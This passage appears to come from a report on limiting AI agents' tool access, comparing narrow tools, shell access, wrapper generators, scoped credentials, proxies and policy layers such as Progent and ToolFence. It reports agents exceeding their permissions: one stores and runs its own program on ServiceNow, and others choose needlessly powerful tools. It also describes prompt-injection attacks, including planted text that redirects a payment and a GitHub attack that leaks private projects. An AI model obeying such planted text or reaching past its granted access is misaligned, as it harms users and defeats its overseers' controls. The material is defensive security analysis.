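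Token use also varied widely in the same experiment. In 13 matched pairs, the agent with GitHub's MCP server used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the agent with a command line, with a median of 0.93. The agent failed 3 of 19 runs with each interface. The choice of program mattered more than the interface, because the program that used the most tokens used about 20 times as many as the one that used the fewest. One program fetched tool descriptions only when the model requested them, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of programs that sent all 44 descriptions every time. Alier Forment and colleagues caution that other differences between the programs could explain this.

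GitHub cut the default tools for its coding assistant, Copilot, from about 40 to 13. Success on coding benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, and responses arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average. But the 13 include a terminal, and the agent can still open most of the others, which GitHub sorted into four groups. GitHub shortened the default list without narrowing the agent's access, so the result supports short lists but provides little evidence about narrow tools.

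### Programs instead of single calls

Narrow tools are inefficient partly because the agent calls them one at a time. If the shop's agent has to check 30 orders, it makes 30 calls, and the model must process 30 replies. Several companies now let the agent write a short program that calls the permitted tools as functions. The program runs in a sandbox, and only its final result returns to the model.

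Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared code execution with ordinary tool calls on ten MCP servers. Code execution used fewer tokens, fewer exchanges with the model and less time on average, with results of similar quality for most tasks. It did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, because the model had to plan every branch in advance and sometimes missed one, whereas an agent making single calls could adjust after each reply. The study used GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, which are now old, and newer models may plan better.

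Agents use fewer tokens when they write programs that call the tools, but this doesn't add operations that the tools lack. When Mak and colleagues let agents write programs that called the 60 tools for the software company, token use fell by about half. The score rose from 45% to 53% with Opus 4.8 and didn't improve with GPT-5.5, so both models still scored well below their results with a shell. On the professional tasks, agents that wrote programs used 15% to 22% fewer tokens but scored slightly lower than with single calls. Mak and colleagues recommend writing programs where security rules require a fixed list of tools, and using a shell where the firm can isolate whatever the agent runs.

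The method also weakens some of the protection narrow tools give. Felendler and colleagues identify 16 classes of attack on agents that write such programs, including some in which text from a tool's reply or error message influences the next program. A check inside `refund_order` would still apply to every refund a program requested. But a program can request hundreds in a loop before the model sees any result, so a daily limit on total refunds becomes more important.

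Coding agents have moved furthest away from narrow tools. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Philipp Schmid, 2026) describes removing every tool from a coding agent except a shell and an image viewer. On a set of coding tasks, the agent did at least as well as a version with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. Schmid gives no figures, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it reverses Schmid's advice from a few months earlier to start with small, robust tools. One reason for the change is that models have become much better at writing short scripts to check their own work.

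*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents with a full set of tools returned to already-edited files 2.8 to 4.6 times per task, depending on the model. Agents with only a shell did so 0.4 to 2.2 times, because they made larger changes at once. Larger changes need fewer calls, but they give a reviewer fewer and bigger steps to inspect.

General access suits coding in a sandbox because nobody can list the necessary commands in advance, and a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. With refunds, developers can list the necessary operations in advance, but they can't discard a bad refund before it takes effect. Even Schmid recommends controlling file access, network access and destructive actions outside the model, and keeps dedicated tools for tasks where they work better, such as controlling a browser.

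### Work whose operations are known in advance

Agents lose few tasks to missing tools when the work is repetitive and the firm knows in advance which operations it involves. For the 126 ERPNext tasks that consisted of creating a record, the server had a tool that could create any kind of record. The tool agents completed 65% of these tasks, and the terminal agents completed 64%. That tool is much broader than `refund_order`, but the similar results suggest that agents lose little by calling a tool that covers what the task needs.

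When tasks repeat, one tool can serve many of them. The 90 equipment orders on ServiceNow involved nine products and a single operation with different details. A firm whose staff mostly order laptops could write that one tool and recover most of the tasks it was losing. If its staff asked for something new each time, each new tool would recover fewer tasks than the last. Google similarly gave narrow APIs to teams with a limited set of known commands and let other teams keep broader access.

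Agents with general access aren't dependable on repetitive work either. Bechard and colleagues tested agents on 33 kinds of ServiceNow task, with ten versions of each. With Opus, the terminal agent completed 79% of the tasks overall, but it completed all ten versions for only 41% of the kinds. With Sonnet, it did so for only 9%. The agents with ready-made tools did worse, and there was no kind of task for which they completed all ten versions. A tool that carries out a whole repeated job in code, with the firm's own rules built in, might do better than both approaches, but none of these experiments included one.

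The shop can estimate its loss before building anything by sampling old customer messages and noting which operation each one needed. If the 12 planned tools would have covered 285 of 300 messages, the expected loss is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. At 5 dollars per lost task, that costs 12,500 dollars a year, compared with 25,000 for the assumed 10%. The saving is slightly more than the yearly difference in engineering cost between narrow tools and sandboxed general access. If the shop instead installed a public server that fitted its work as badly as the ones in the ServiceNow study, it would lose 35% to 40% of its tasks and pay staff roughly 87,000 to 101,000 dollars a year to finish them.

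## Generating wrappers automatically

Most published MCP servers do little more than pass requests to an API, so a program can write them. The most thoroughly tested generator is AutoMCP, which turns an OpenAPI specification into an MCP server. Mastouri, Ksontini and Kessentini introduced it in *Making REST APIs Agent-Ready* (July 2025), where they corrected faulty specifications by hand. *From REST to MCP*, the later version of the study, added automatic repairs and tested more APIs.

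### From a specification to a server

The basic version of AutoMCP follows fixed rules and works in four steps:

1. It reads the specification, detects which version of the OpenAPI format it uses, and finds the web address for requests.
2. It resolves references. A specification usually defines a shared item, such as a customer identifier, once and points to it from elsewhere. AutoMCP copies the definition into each place that needs it and cleans up duplicate or invalid names.
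3. It extracts the authentication rules, meaning the kind of credential the service expects, and creates a settings file with a blank for each key or password. Some services use OAuth, in which a program receives a temporary token after a user logs in. For these, AutoMCP also writes a small program that handles the login.
4. It writes one tool per operation. Each tool checks its inputs, attaches the credential, sends the request and returns the reply.

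Someone then fills in the credentials and starts the server.

Mastouri and colleagues generated servers for 77 APIs with 8,890 operations in total and tried a sample of 2,190 calls. Of these, 1,666 (76%) worked at the first attempt. Every sampled call worked for 59 of the APIs, including all 11 calls to Square.

The failures clustered by API because a single error in a specification can disable every tool made from it. In 15 of the 18 APIs with failures, all or most of the sampled calls failed. About four fifths of the failed calls came from specifications that omitted or misstated the authentication rules. All 151 calls to the payment company Stripe failed for this reason. Most of the other failures came from faulty web addresses and from required headers missing from the specification.

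### Repairing the specification

Many of the repairs are small. The specification for Apaleo, a hotel software company, described an OAuth login but omitted the address where a program collects its token. The main correction adds the line marked with a plus sign (the addresses are replaced with descriptions here):

```
securitySchemes:
  oauth2:
    type: oauth2
    flows:
      authorizationCode:
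        authorizationUrl: <Apaleo's login page>
+       tokenUrl: <Apaleo's token service>
```

Apaleo's specification also had a faulty base address. With both errors corrected, all 33 sampled calls worked.

The 2025 version of the study gives a proxy for the human effort. It covered 50 APIs, and 783 of 1,023 sampled calls worked at first. The researchers then edited nine specifications by hand, after which all but one of the calls worked. The other 41 APIs needed no changes. The edits came to 174 lines, an average of 19 per faulty specification. The median was 11, but one mapping service raised the average because it needed 102 lines to declare the same API key separately for multiple operations. Three specifications needed a single line each.

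Those counts leave out the work of finding the errors. Three researchers independently read server logs and network traffic to work out why calls had failed. They also ran the sampled calls through a chat program and checked the results, for example by listing a project's tasks to confirm that a new one had appeared. The study doesn't report how many hours this work took.

In the later version, a component called SpecFix compares the specification with the vendor's documentation and uses a language model to write a minimal correction. It found 19 of the 20 defects it was designed to find and repaired 16 of them correctly. Successful calls rose to 2,063 of 2,190 (94.2%). Stripe and GitHub accounted for 232 of the 397 extra successes, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on those two specifications.

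Two of the three wrong repairs inserted a placeholder web address, because the documentation didn't contain the real one. In the third, the model chose a standard login token for a service that expects its own kind of header. SpecFix also broke 10 working calls by adding login requirements to operations that were public or only sometimes needed a login.

These mistakes are easy to notice because the calls fail. A wrong address could do more harm if it belonged to an outside party, since the generated tool sends the firm's credential with every request. Someone should therefore read the repairs before giving the server a real key. This takes little time when a repair is only a few lines long.

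### Reducing the number of tools

One tool per operation would give an agent 1,114 tools for GitHub alone. AutoMCP shortens the list by imitating the developers of official servers. It removes six kinds of operation that they mostly omit: authentication, permissions, settings, user management, deletion, and anything the vendor has marked as outdated. It then merges pairs of operations that read the same data, such as listing all projects and fetching one project.

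Filtering and merging cut the total from 8,890 tools to 6,768 and the median per API from 73 to 49, still far above the median of 18 on official servers that rely entirely on the vendor's API. Cutting further probably requires judgement about what users want to do, and Mastouri and colleagues leave that to future work.

The filter is a poor substitute for a safety policy, since refunds aren't among those six kinds. AutoMCP also removes an operation only if all of its labels are on the list of unwanted kinds, so an operation that deletes stored data could remain because it also has a label for data storage.

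### Generating servers from code

Some useful software has no web API or specification, only source code. Code2MCP, the system that Ouyang and colleagues compared with graduate students, uses several language-model agents to convert a code project into an MCP server. The agents download the project, install its dependencies, choose functions worth offering, and write tools and tests for them. If a test fails, one agent diagnoses the error and another rewrites the affected code. They repeat this until the tests pass or they run out of attempts.

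Code2MCP converted 32 of 50 scientific projects (64%). Of these, 24 passed the basic tests on the first try, and the other eight passed after going through the repair loop. Success ranged from two of five projects in physics to four of five in mathematics, astronomy and linguistics. The most common problems were rebuilding a project's software environment and working out how to call its functions. Code2MCP used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a current model would probably convert more.

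The students took hours per project, while Code2MCP took tens of minutes and had similar success rates in most fields. This is one of the few direct comparisons of human and automated wrapper-building, but it measures elapsed time rather than labour, and it did not include any review of the finished wrappers. If no review is needed, the saving in labour is larger than the difference in elapsed time, because a person can do other work while Code2MCP runs.

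### Working calls and limited calls

In the AutoMCP tests, a call counted as successful if the service accepted it and the expected change took place. An `unlinked` refund to a stranger's card would meet that standard, and a tool that AutoMCP generated from Square's specification would allow it.

Square could declare a maximum amount in its specification, but that maximum would apply to every merchant. Even a better generator couldn't extract the shop's own limits, because the specification doesn't contain them. A firm could write down its policy and have a language model turn it into access rules, but somebody would still have to decide the policy.

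Automated tests of generated servers can also fail to detect that a tool has no limits. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark in which agents create MCP servers, first checks that each server's tool list follows a standard format and that the server starts and responds in three separate launches. A refund tool without a cap would pass both checks.

Error messages are another gap, though a program could probably close much of it. A simple wrapper returns the service's own error text, which was usually written for developers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines agents that can act only by calling tools, so they cannot follow advice such as "Wait before retrying". Replacing that advice with the name of the call to repeat raised the agents' recovery rate from 6% to 88% and added about one call.

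### Code and finished software

A general coding agent can do more than AutoMCP. If the shop explains its rules, the agent can write `refund_order` with the cap, the ownership check, the log and a set of tests. Nobody seems to have measured how much labour this saves for MCP servers. Tounoussi and colleagues collected more than 620,000 code reviews from MCP server projects, but leave the effort of reviewing agents' contributions to future research. Studies of ordinary software are the best available proxies.

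Developers report finishing in minutes what used to take a whole day, according to MIT Sloan, but the amount of finished software has increased much less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

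Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which the output of each stage combines with human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights (an assumption made here for illustration) is:

```
output = (0.5 × code^-3 + 0.5 × human effort^-3)^(-1/3)
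```

The exponent of -3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 - 1) / 0.25 = -3. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. Output can grow beyond that only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

The study mainly covers public projects and app stores and excludes internal business software, which `refund_order` would be. An internal tool needs no marketing or app-store release, so coding may account for a larger share of its cost. But a tool that pays out money needs more careful checking than most apps.

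### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company, whose situation is closer to the shop's. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, up to April 2026.

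The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase.

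Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The difference matters for narrow tools because `refund_order` has to connect to the order database, which may be among the shop's oldest software.

The AI cost much less than the developers. Spending on the main coding tool reached 856 dollars per developer in April 2026, or roughly 19 dollars per pull request. If each of the shop's 12 tools took five pull requests, the AI would cost about 1,160 dollars, compared with 28,800 dollars for labour in the original budget.

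Much of the strain fell on code review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

### Whether people still need to review the code

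These figures may mean that review will become the largest part of the work on a narrow tool. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, though they didn't need more rounds of revision. A larger study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), did find 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

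Firms may also save money by skipping the review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI developers' public projects, people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators", the heaviest users of coding agents. AI isn't the only reason, since people reviewed only about half of that group's work in early 2024, before agents were in use. Skipping review is a false saving for a narrow tool, because the firm uses review to find out whether the tool's limits work.

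There is also good evidence that the review problem is temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked public projects that use coding agents. The share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. Some of the drop may come from automated reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automation replaced some human review, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

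An automated reviewer is well suited to much of the work on a narrow tool. It can try to refund another customer's order, send a negative amount, or split a large refund into several small ones, and it can repeat these attacks after every update, which a person would soon tire of doing. A current model with written rules to check against may well be more thorough than a busy colleague.

However, the low number of reversals is weaker evidence than it looks. A `refund_order` that lacks the ownership check works for every honest customer, so nobody would have a reason to reverse the change until someone exploited it. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss defects and incidents. Problems also have to be fixed once they are found. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that automatic code checkers could detect were still in the latest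 version of the code.

Automation seems likely to make it easy to check code against a written rule. It helps less when the rule is missing or wrong. If the shop never considered `unlinked` refunds, a reviewing agent might raise the question, but it can't determine whether the shop sometimes needs them. So the shop still needs someone who understands its refunds to approve the list of rules, even if nobody reads the code. Approving the rules for 12 tools might take a few days, and later tools that reuse the same rules might take less time.

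### Cheaper tools in the shop's budget

If coding agents cut the labour for each tool from three days to one, with people spending that day deciding the limits and checking the result, building 12 tools would cost 9,600 dollars instead of 28,800. Both labour figures are assumptions. Spread over three years, the saving is 6,400 dollars a year. If nothing else changes, the total extra cost of narrow tools falls from 37,133 dollars a year to 30,733, and the break-even loss per incident falls from about 743,000 dollars to 615,000. The change is modest because most of the extra cost comes from tasks that the tools can't handle.

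Cheaper tools matter more if the shop builds more of them. If 12 additional tools cut lost tasks from 10% to 5%, that would save 12,500 dollars a year.

| | Three days per tool | One day per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of 12 more tools, with maintenance | $16,800 | $10,400 |
| Yearly saving from recovered tasks | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Net effect | $4,300 loss | $2,100 gain |

The shop would build those tools at the new price instead of leaving the tasks to its staff, as it would have at the old price. The calculation keeps maintenance at 600 dollars a year per tool, which is now more than two thirds of each new tool's yearly cost, so any further large saving would have to come from maintenance. Agents could help reduce that cost by rerunning tests and updating wrappers, provided they preserve the limits people added.

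### Progress in general access

The models that make narrow tools easier to build also make general access more useful. A fixed set of tools may therefore be worse than general access on a growing share of tasks, as Bechard and colleagues' results suggested.

At 5 dollars per lost task, losing another 1,280 tasks a year, or about 2.6% of the shop's 50,000, would cancel the saving of 6,400 dollars. If a new model lets an agent with general access handle that many more requests, and the 12 tools don't cover them, the cost advantage of general access is as large as before. Coding agents can also set up the sandbox and proxy that general access needs, so the 8,000 dollars budgeted for those should fall too.

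Narrow tools could keep up with customers' requests if firms could add them quickly enough. When an agent has no tool for a request, it could pass the customer to staff and ask a coding agent to draft one. A person would approve the new tool before the next such request. Common requests would soon have their own tools. One-off requests would still go to staff because the tool would arrive too late, whereas an agent with general access could handle them immediately.

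## Limiting access without a wrapper for each operation

The shop can limit what the agent does without writing a separate tool for every job. It can restrict the agent's key, filter the requests the agent sends, or write rules that one program applies to every tool call. Each method needs less code than a set of tools like `refund_order`, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do.

### What the substitutes cost

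The service enforces the limits on a scoped credential. A proxy is a program that holds the key and checks each web request before forwarding it. A policy layer checks the tool name and arguments in each call against written rules before the tool runs, so developers can keep their existing tools.

Nobody appears to have timed the work of setting these up, so the table lists kinds of work instead of hours.

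| | Per platform | Per operation | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credential | Create an account and role; store and replace the key | Nothing, if the platform has a matching permission | Nothing for a permanent key; a new token for a temporary one |
| Proxy | Connect the key, route the traffic, set up the log | A rule for each operation that needs its own limits | Almost nothing |
| Policy layer | Connect it to the agent; mark the risky arguments | A rule, unless a model writes it | Model calls to write rules, and some approvals |
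| Narrow tools | Connect the key | Design, code, tests and review | Almost nothing |

The first row understates the work for a firm with many tools. Microsoft points out on the developer blog for Foundry, its platform for building agents, that every new tool adds another scope, token exchange, consent path and retry path. A firm that gives each tool its own credential therefore still has to write code for each tool, although that code handles connections rather than business rules.

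### Limits on the credential

Bechard and colleagues, the ServiceNow researchers who favour terminal agents, argue that firms should limit what the agent's credential allows rather than which commands it can run. An agent with curl, the usual command for sending API requests, can reach the whole API, and if the firm forbids curl, the agent can write a short script that does the same thing. A restricted account limits every command at once. For example, an agent that only looks things up can have a read-only key.

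Bechard and colleagues also found that a short tool list can fail to limit what an agent does. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with ready-made tools had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to store a program on the platform and then ran it. An account without permission to create programs would have prevented this.

Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that they argued for limits on the credential without testing them. They ran no attacks and didn't compare restricted accounts with unrestricted ones.

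*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who connects an agent to GitHub's MCP server with an older type of token, which covers every project the programmer can access. The agent can then use about 40 tools in all those projects, and 16 of the tools can change things. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one project. Security researchers have shown that a malicious instruction in a public project can make such an agent read private projects and publish what it finds. A newer, fine-grained token with read access to the one project would have prevented that attack.

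The programmer's next task, however, might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. Somebody then has to issue another token for each kind of task or leave a broad one in place. GitHub lets an app request tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named projects and permissions, so a program can issue them, but it still needs a way to determine which permissions to request. Most people seem to choose the broad option. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Those workflows weren't AI agents, but the same people set permissions for agents. Agents also use spare permissions. In another study Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios.

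Most credentials are also too coarse to set the limits that matter for payments. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sorts actions into five classes (list, read, tag, write and manage permissions), and a maximum amount doesn't fit into any of them.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the gap with a `send_money` tool, which takes a recipient and an amount. A user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to BillPay, but an attacker has planted text in another tool's output instructing the agent to send the money to Mallory instead. Both calls use the same tool, key and amount, so a bank that checks only the key will accept either. A bank could offer keys with a fixed list of recipients, but the firm depends on the bank to build that.

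### A proxy that filters requests

A proxy can enforce limits that the service doesn't offer, because it can read the whole request. For refunds, the shop could write a rule that rejects any request with `unlinked` set to true or an amount above 100 dollars. The proxy could also add up the day's refunds and block further ones once they reach a fixed total. A single rule can also cover many operations, such as one that lets the agent read anything except stored card details.

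Web requests are a good place to apply such rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that rules about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, because a click has no fixed meaning. But whatever the agent clicks, the browser eventually sends a web request that specifies the intended action. The paper describes ceLLMate, a system that checks those requests using information from the website's developers about what each one does.

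The refund request doesn't contain enough information to check who owns the order. To check this, the proxy would need the same login details and database lookup as `refund_order`, so the shop would be writing most of that tool inside the proxy. A proxy therefore takes the least work for limits that depend only on what is in the request.

Some firms have moved in this direction, including Microsoft with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running. Jaloza (2026) reports in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that permanent credentials made the agent riskier and human review limited what it could do alone, so Microsoft moved control from the model to the software around it. A firm could also combine a proxy with the generic request tool that did well in the ServiceNow tests. It would then need to set up an address and credentials for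 each platform, but not a tool for each operation.

### Progent

A policy layer needs rules, and writing them by hand for every possible request would take more work than writing tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write most of these rules. The results below come from the system's May 2026 revision.

A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. For a tool that copies Square's refund endpoint, the rules might look like this (simplified):

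```
Written by the shop, for every task:
  forbid refund_payment when { unlinked == true }
  forbid refund_payment when { 100 < amount }

Written by a model, for this task:
  allow refund_payment when { payment_id == "P-2088" }
```

Progent works as follows:

1. Developers or managers write any permanent rules by hand. Rules for a single task can't override them.
2. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first rules for the task. It hasn't yet seen any emails, web pages or other material that an attacker could have altered.
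3. The agent proposes a call. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, looks for a matching rule. It tries "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
4. After a call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, which could contain an attack. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes new rules.
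5. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions with certainty, compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they only narrow the agent's access. If they widen it, they need approval.

For step 5, let A(P) be the set of all calls that the rules P allow. The solver tests whether

```
A(new rules) ⊆ A(old rules)
```

meaning that the old rules already allowed every call the new ones allow. Lowering a cap from 100 dollars to 30 passes this test, while raising it to 200 or adding a tool fails. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules therefore can't widen the agent's access without someone's approval. The solver can't tell whether the original rules were sensible.

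Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, these tests automatically approved every widening of the rules. When a careful person reviewed all the rules for AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

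The first set of rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks on AgentDojo, cutting them to 2.5% without any later changes. That is encouraging for firms that state clearly what they want in their requests.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and attacks succeed less often against newer models. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, 6.8% of the time with no protection and 0.5% of the time with Progent. So a policy layer prevents fewer attacks on a better model, at least until attackers improve too.

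Shi and colleagues publish no figures for the extra time or tokens, but they report that 6% of rule changes widened access and needed approval. Assuming two changes for each of the shop's 50,000 yearly tasks, staff would receive 6,000 approval requests a year. At a minute each, that would be 100 hours of work, or 3,000 dollars at 30 dollars an hour.

Connecting Progent to an agent takes a few lines of code. Users who can't change the agent's code can send its traffic through a separate Progent program, but this doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

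### ToolFence

ToolFence, from November 2026, pays closer attention to where each argument came from. Before the agent starts, a model reads only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. For each tool the task needs, it writes a permission that states how many times the agent may use the tool and how to treat each argument:

- Fixed: the value must match the user's request, like the recipient and the 100 dollars in the payment to BillPay.
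- Derived: the value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, such as the account number in a bill the user named.
- Free: the agent may choose the value, because it carries little risk.

When the agent proposes a call, an ordinary program checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. It allows one payment to BillPay and rejects a second because no uses are left. It also rejects the payment to Mallory because the recipient is wrong.

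If no permission covers a call, a separate model reviews it and can issue a new permission for the task. The agent must then propose the call again and pass the same check. ToolFence stores the general form of approved permissions, without their values, so the model doesn't have to review similar cases every time.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models. The table gives the results for Qwen3-max, with the figure for the unprotected agent first.

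| Benchmark | Main type of attack | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in what the agent reads | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | Planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
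| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

The protection lowered ordinary task success by 1 to 4 points, far less than the 35 to 40 points that agents lost with unmodified public tools in the ServiceNow study. The two experiments used different tasks, but the contrast makes sense because a policy layer leaves every tool in place and checks each call separately.

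AgentLAB shows that this approach is vulnerable to attackers who spread their instructions over several records. This makes a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model sometimes grants a permission that is too broad. Almost three in ten of these attacks still succeeded.

On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier defence that makes the agent plan its work as a restricted program, took 81.7 seconds. Li and colleagues report that the agent used about as many tokens as it did without ToolFence, but that count excludes the models that write and review permissions, so the total is unknown.

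In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing the checks on argument values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed that rate, but tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no protection, because the initial rules had left out steps that the tasks required.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues checked 285 unauthorised calls. A check on the tool's name alone let 254 of them through. Adding a check on the source of the arguments reduced this to 231, then adding one on the stage of the task reduced it to 118, and adding one on the number of uses reduced it to 5. The last two checks look especially good partly because the researchers had added calls made at the wrong stage or repeated too often. Even so, the result for the name check suggests that a list of permitted tools is weak protection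 on its own.

### Deciding what a task needs

All these systems need a person or a model to determine what the agent should be allowed to do. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent has no developer who can do this, because its task comes from a request in everyday language, which can change from minute to minute.

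In their example, a user asks the agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The only GitLab access the agent needs is to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request alone, which is safe but loses useful context. Otherwise it has to work them out while the agent's memory contains comments from strangers.

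Rules derived from a request can be too narrow, as in the ToolFence test without a reviewing model, or too wide, as in the attacks that succeeded on AgentLAB. Asking a person each time doesn't solve this if people get permission requests and approve them without checking. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, although many of those requests were probably reasonable.

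A more basic problem for the refund agent is that Progent and ToolFence both assume the user is honest and derive permissions from the user's request. The shop's user is a customer, who may be the attacker. If a customer asks for 5,000 dollars on a new card, a model that faithfully turns the request into rules will permit it. The five calls that got past all of ToolFence's checks came from a similar case, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

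So the shop would have to write its refund rules by hand, as in the Progent example above. Those rules require the same decisions as `refund_order`, so a policy layer saves the shop the coding, but the shop still has to make most of the decisions. A policy layer saves more work when the user is an employee whose requests the firm can trust.

Parkinson and colleagues propose showing agents a price for each permission. The agent starts with a few basic permissions and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget. More powerful permissions cost more, and a fixed ceiling forbids certain combinations at any price. In their example, an agent has to repair a failing build. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and reading and writing it costs 12. The agent reads first, borrows write access only once it knows what to change, and returns it after 6 minutes. This costs 93 units in total,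 compared with 240 for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

These numbers come from a simulation with settings that the researchers chose, and nobody has tested whether real agents would economise in this way. The proposal also shifts the specification problem to the owner, who has to set the basic permissions, the prices and the ceiling. One ceiling in the example forbids an agent from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and the power to change things outside. The shop's agent reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds, so this ceiling would stop it from paying any refund without a person's approval.

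### Support from platforms

Companies that sell agent platforms are starting to build in some of this machinery, which should reduce the cost for each buyer. Microsoft's guide *Designing Least-Privilege Tool Access for AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry*, from October 2026, recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires, under the correct identity, and recording why each call was allowed or denied. Earlier advice from Microsoft (2026) says that each agent should also have its own account, a stated purpose and a named owner.

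The guide's standard is stricter than giving each agent one fixed role, because the right permissions depend on the task. A platform can supply the accounts, the checks and the log, but the buyer still has to specify which permissions each task needs.

Buyers also need to know where a platform makes its checks. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes a demonstration built on another Microsoft product, with separate agents for sales, finance and stock. All three used one MCP server with eight tools, and the platform limited each agent to its own share of them, regardless of the model's output. But Gomez had written the server without authentication, so the limits applied only to calls that came through the platform. A firm that relies on a policy layer should therefore also require a credential for the tools behind it.

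### The refund example under each method

The table compares the methods only for refunds. Only the task losses in ToolFence's tests were measured, and the other entries follow from how the methods work.

| | Labour | Limits it can express | Log | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credential | Choose and test a role | Kinds of operation; rarely an amount or a recipient | The service's own records, under the agent's account | Everything the role permits |
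| Proxy | Set up once, then write a few rules | Amount, `unlinked`, daily total; ownership only with a lookup | Full requests and the reason for each block | Everything the rules let through |
| Policy layer | Connect once, then write the refund rules by hand | Amount, `unlinked`, the payment to refund; in ToolFence, the number of refunds per task | Tool, arguments and the rule that decided | Most; 1 to 4 points fewer in ToolFence's tests |
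| `refund_order` | Decide, code, test and review | All of these, including ownership | Order, customer, amount and the result of each check | Only refunds that the developers planned for |

Progent's rules apply to each call separately, and ToolFence counts uses within a task, so neither caps the daily total across customers. Surapani and colleagues name limiting combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in this field.

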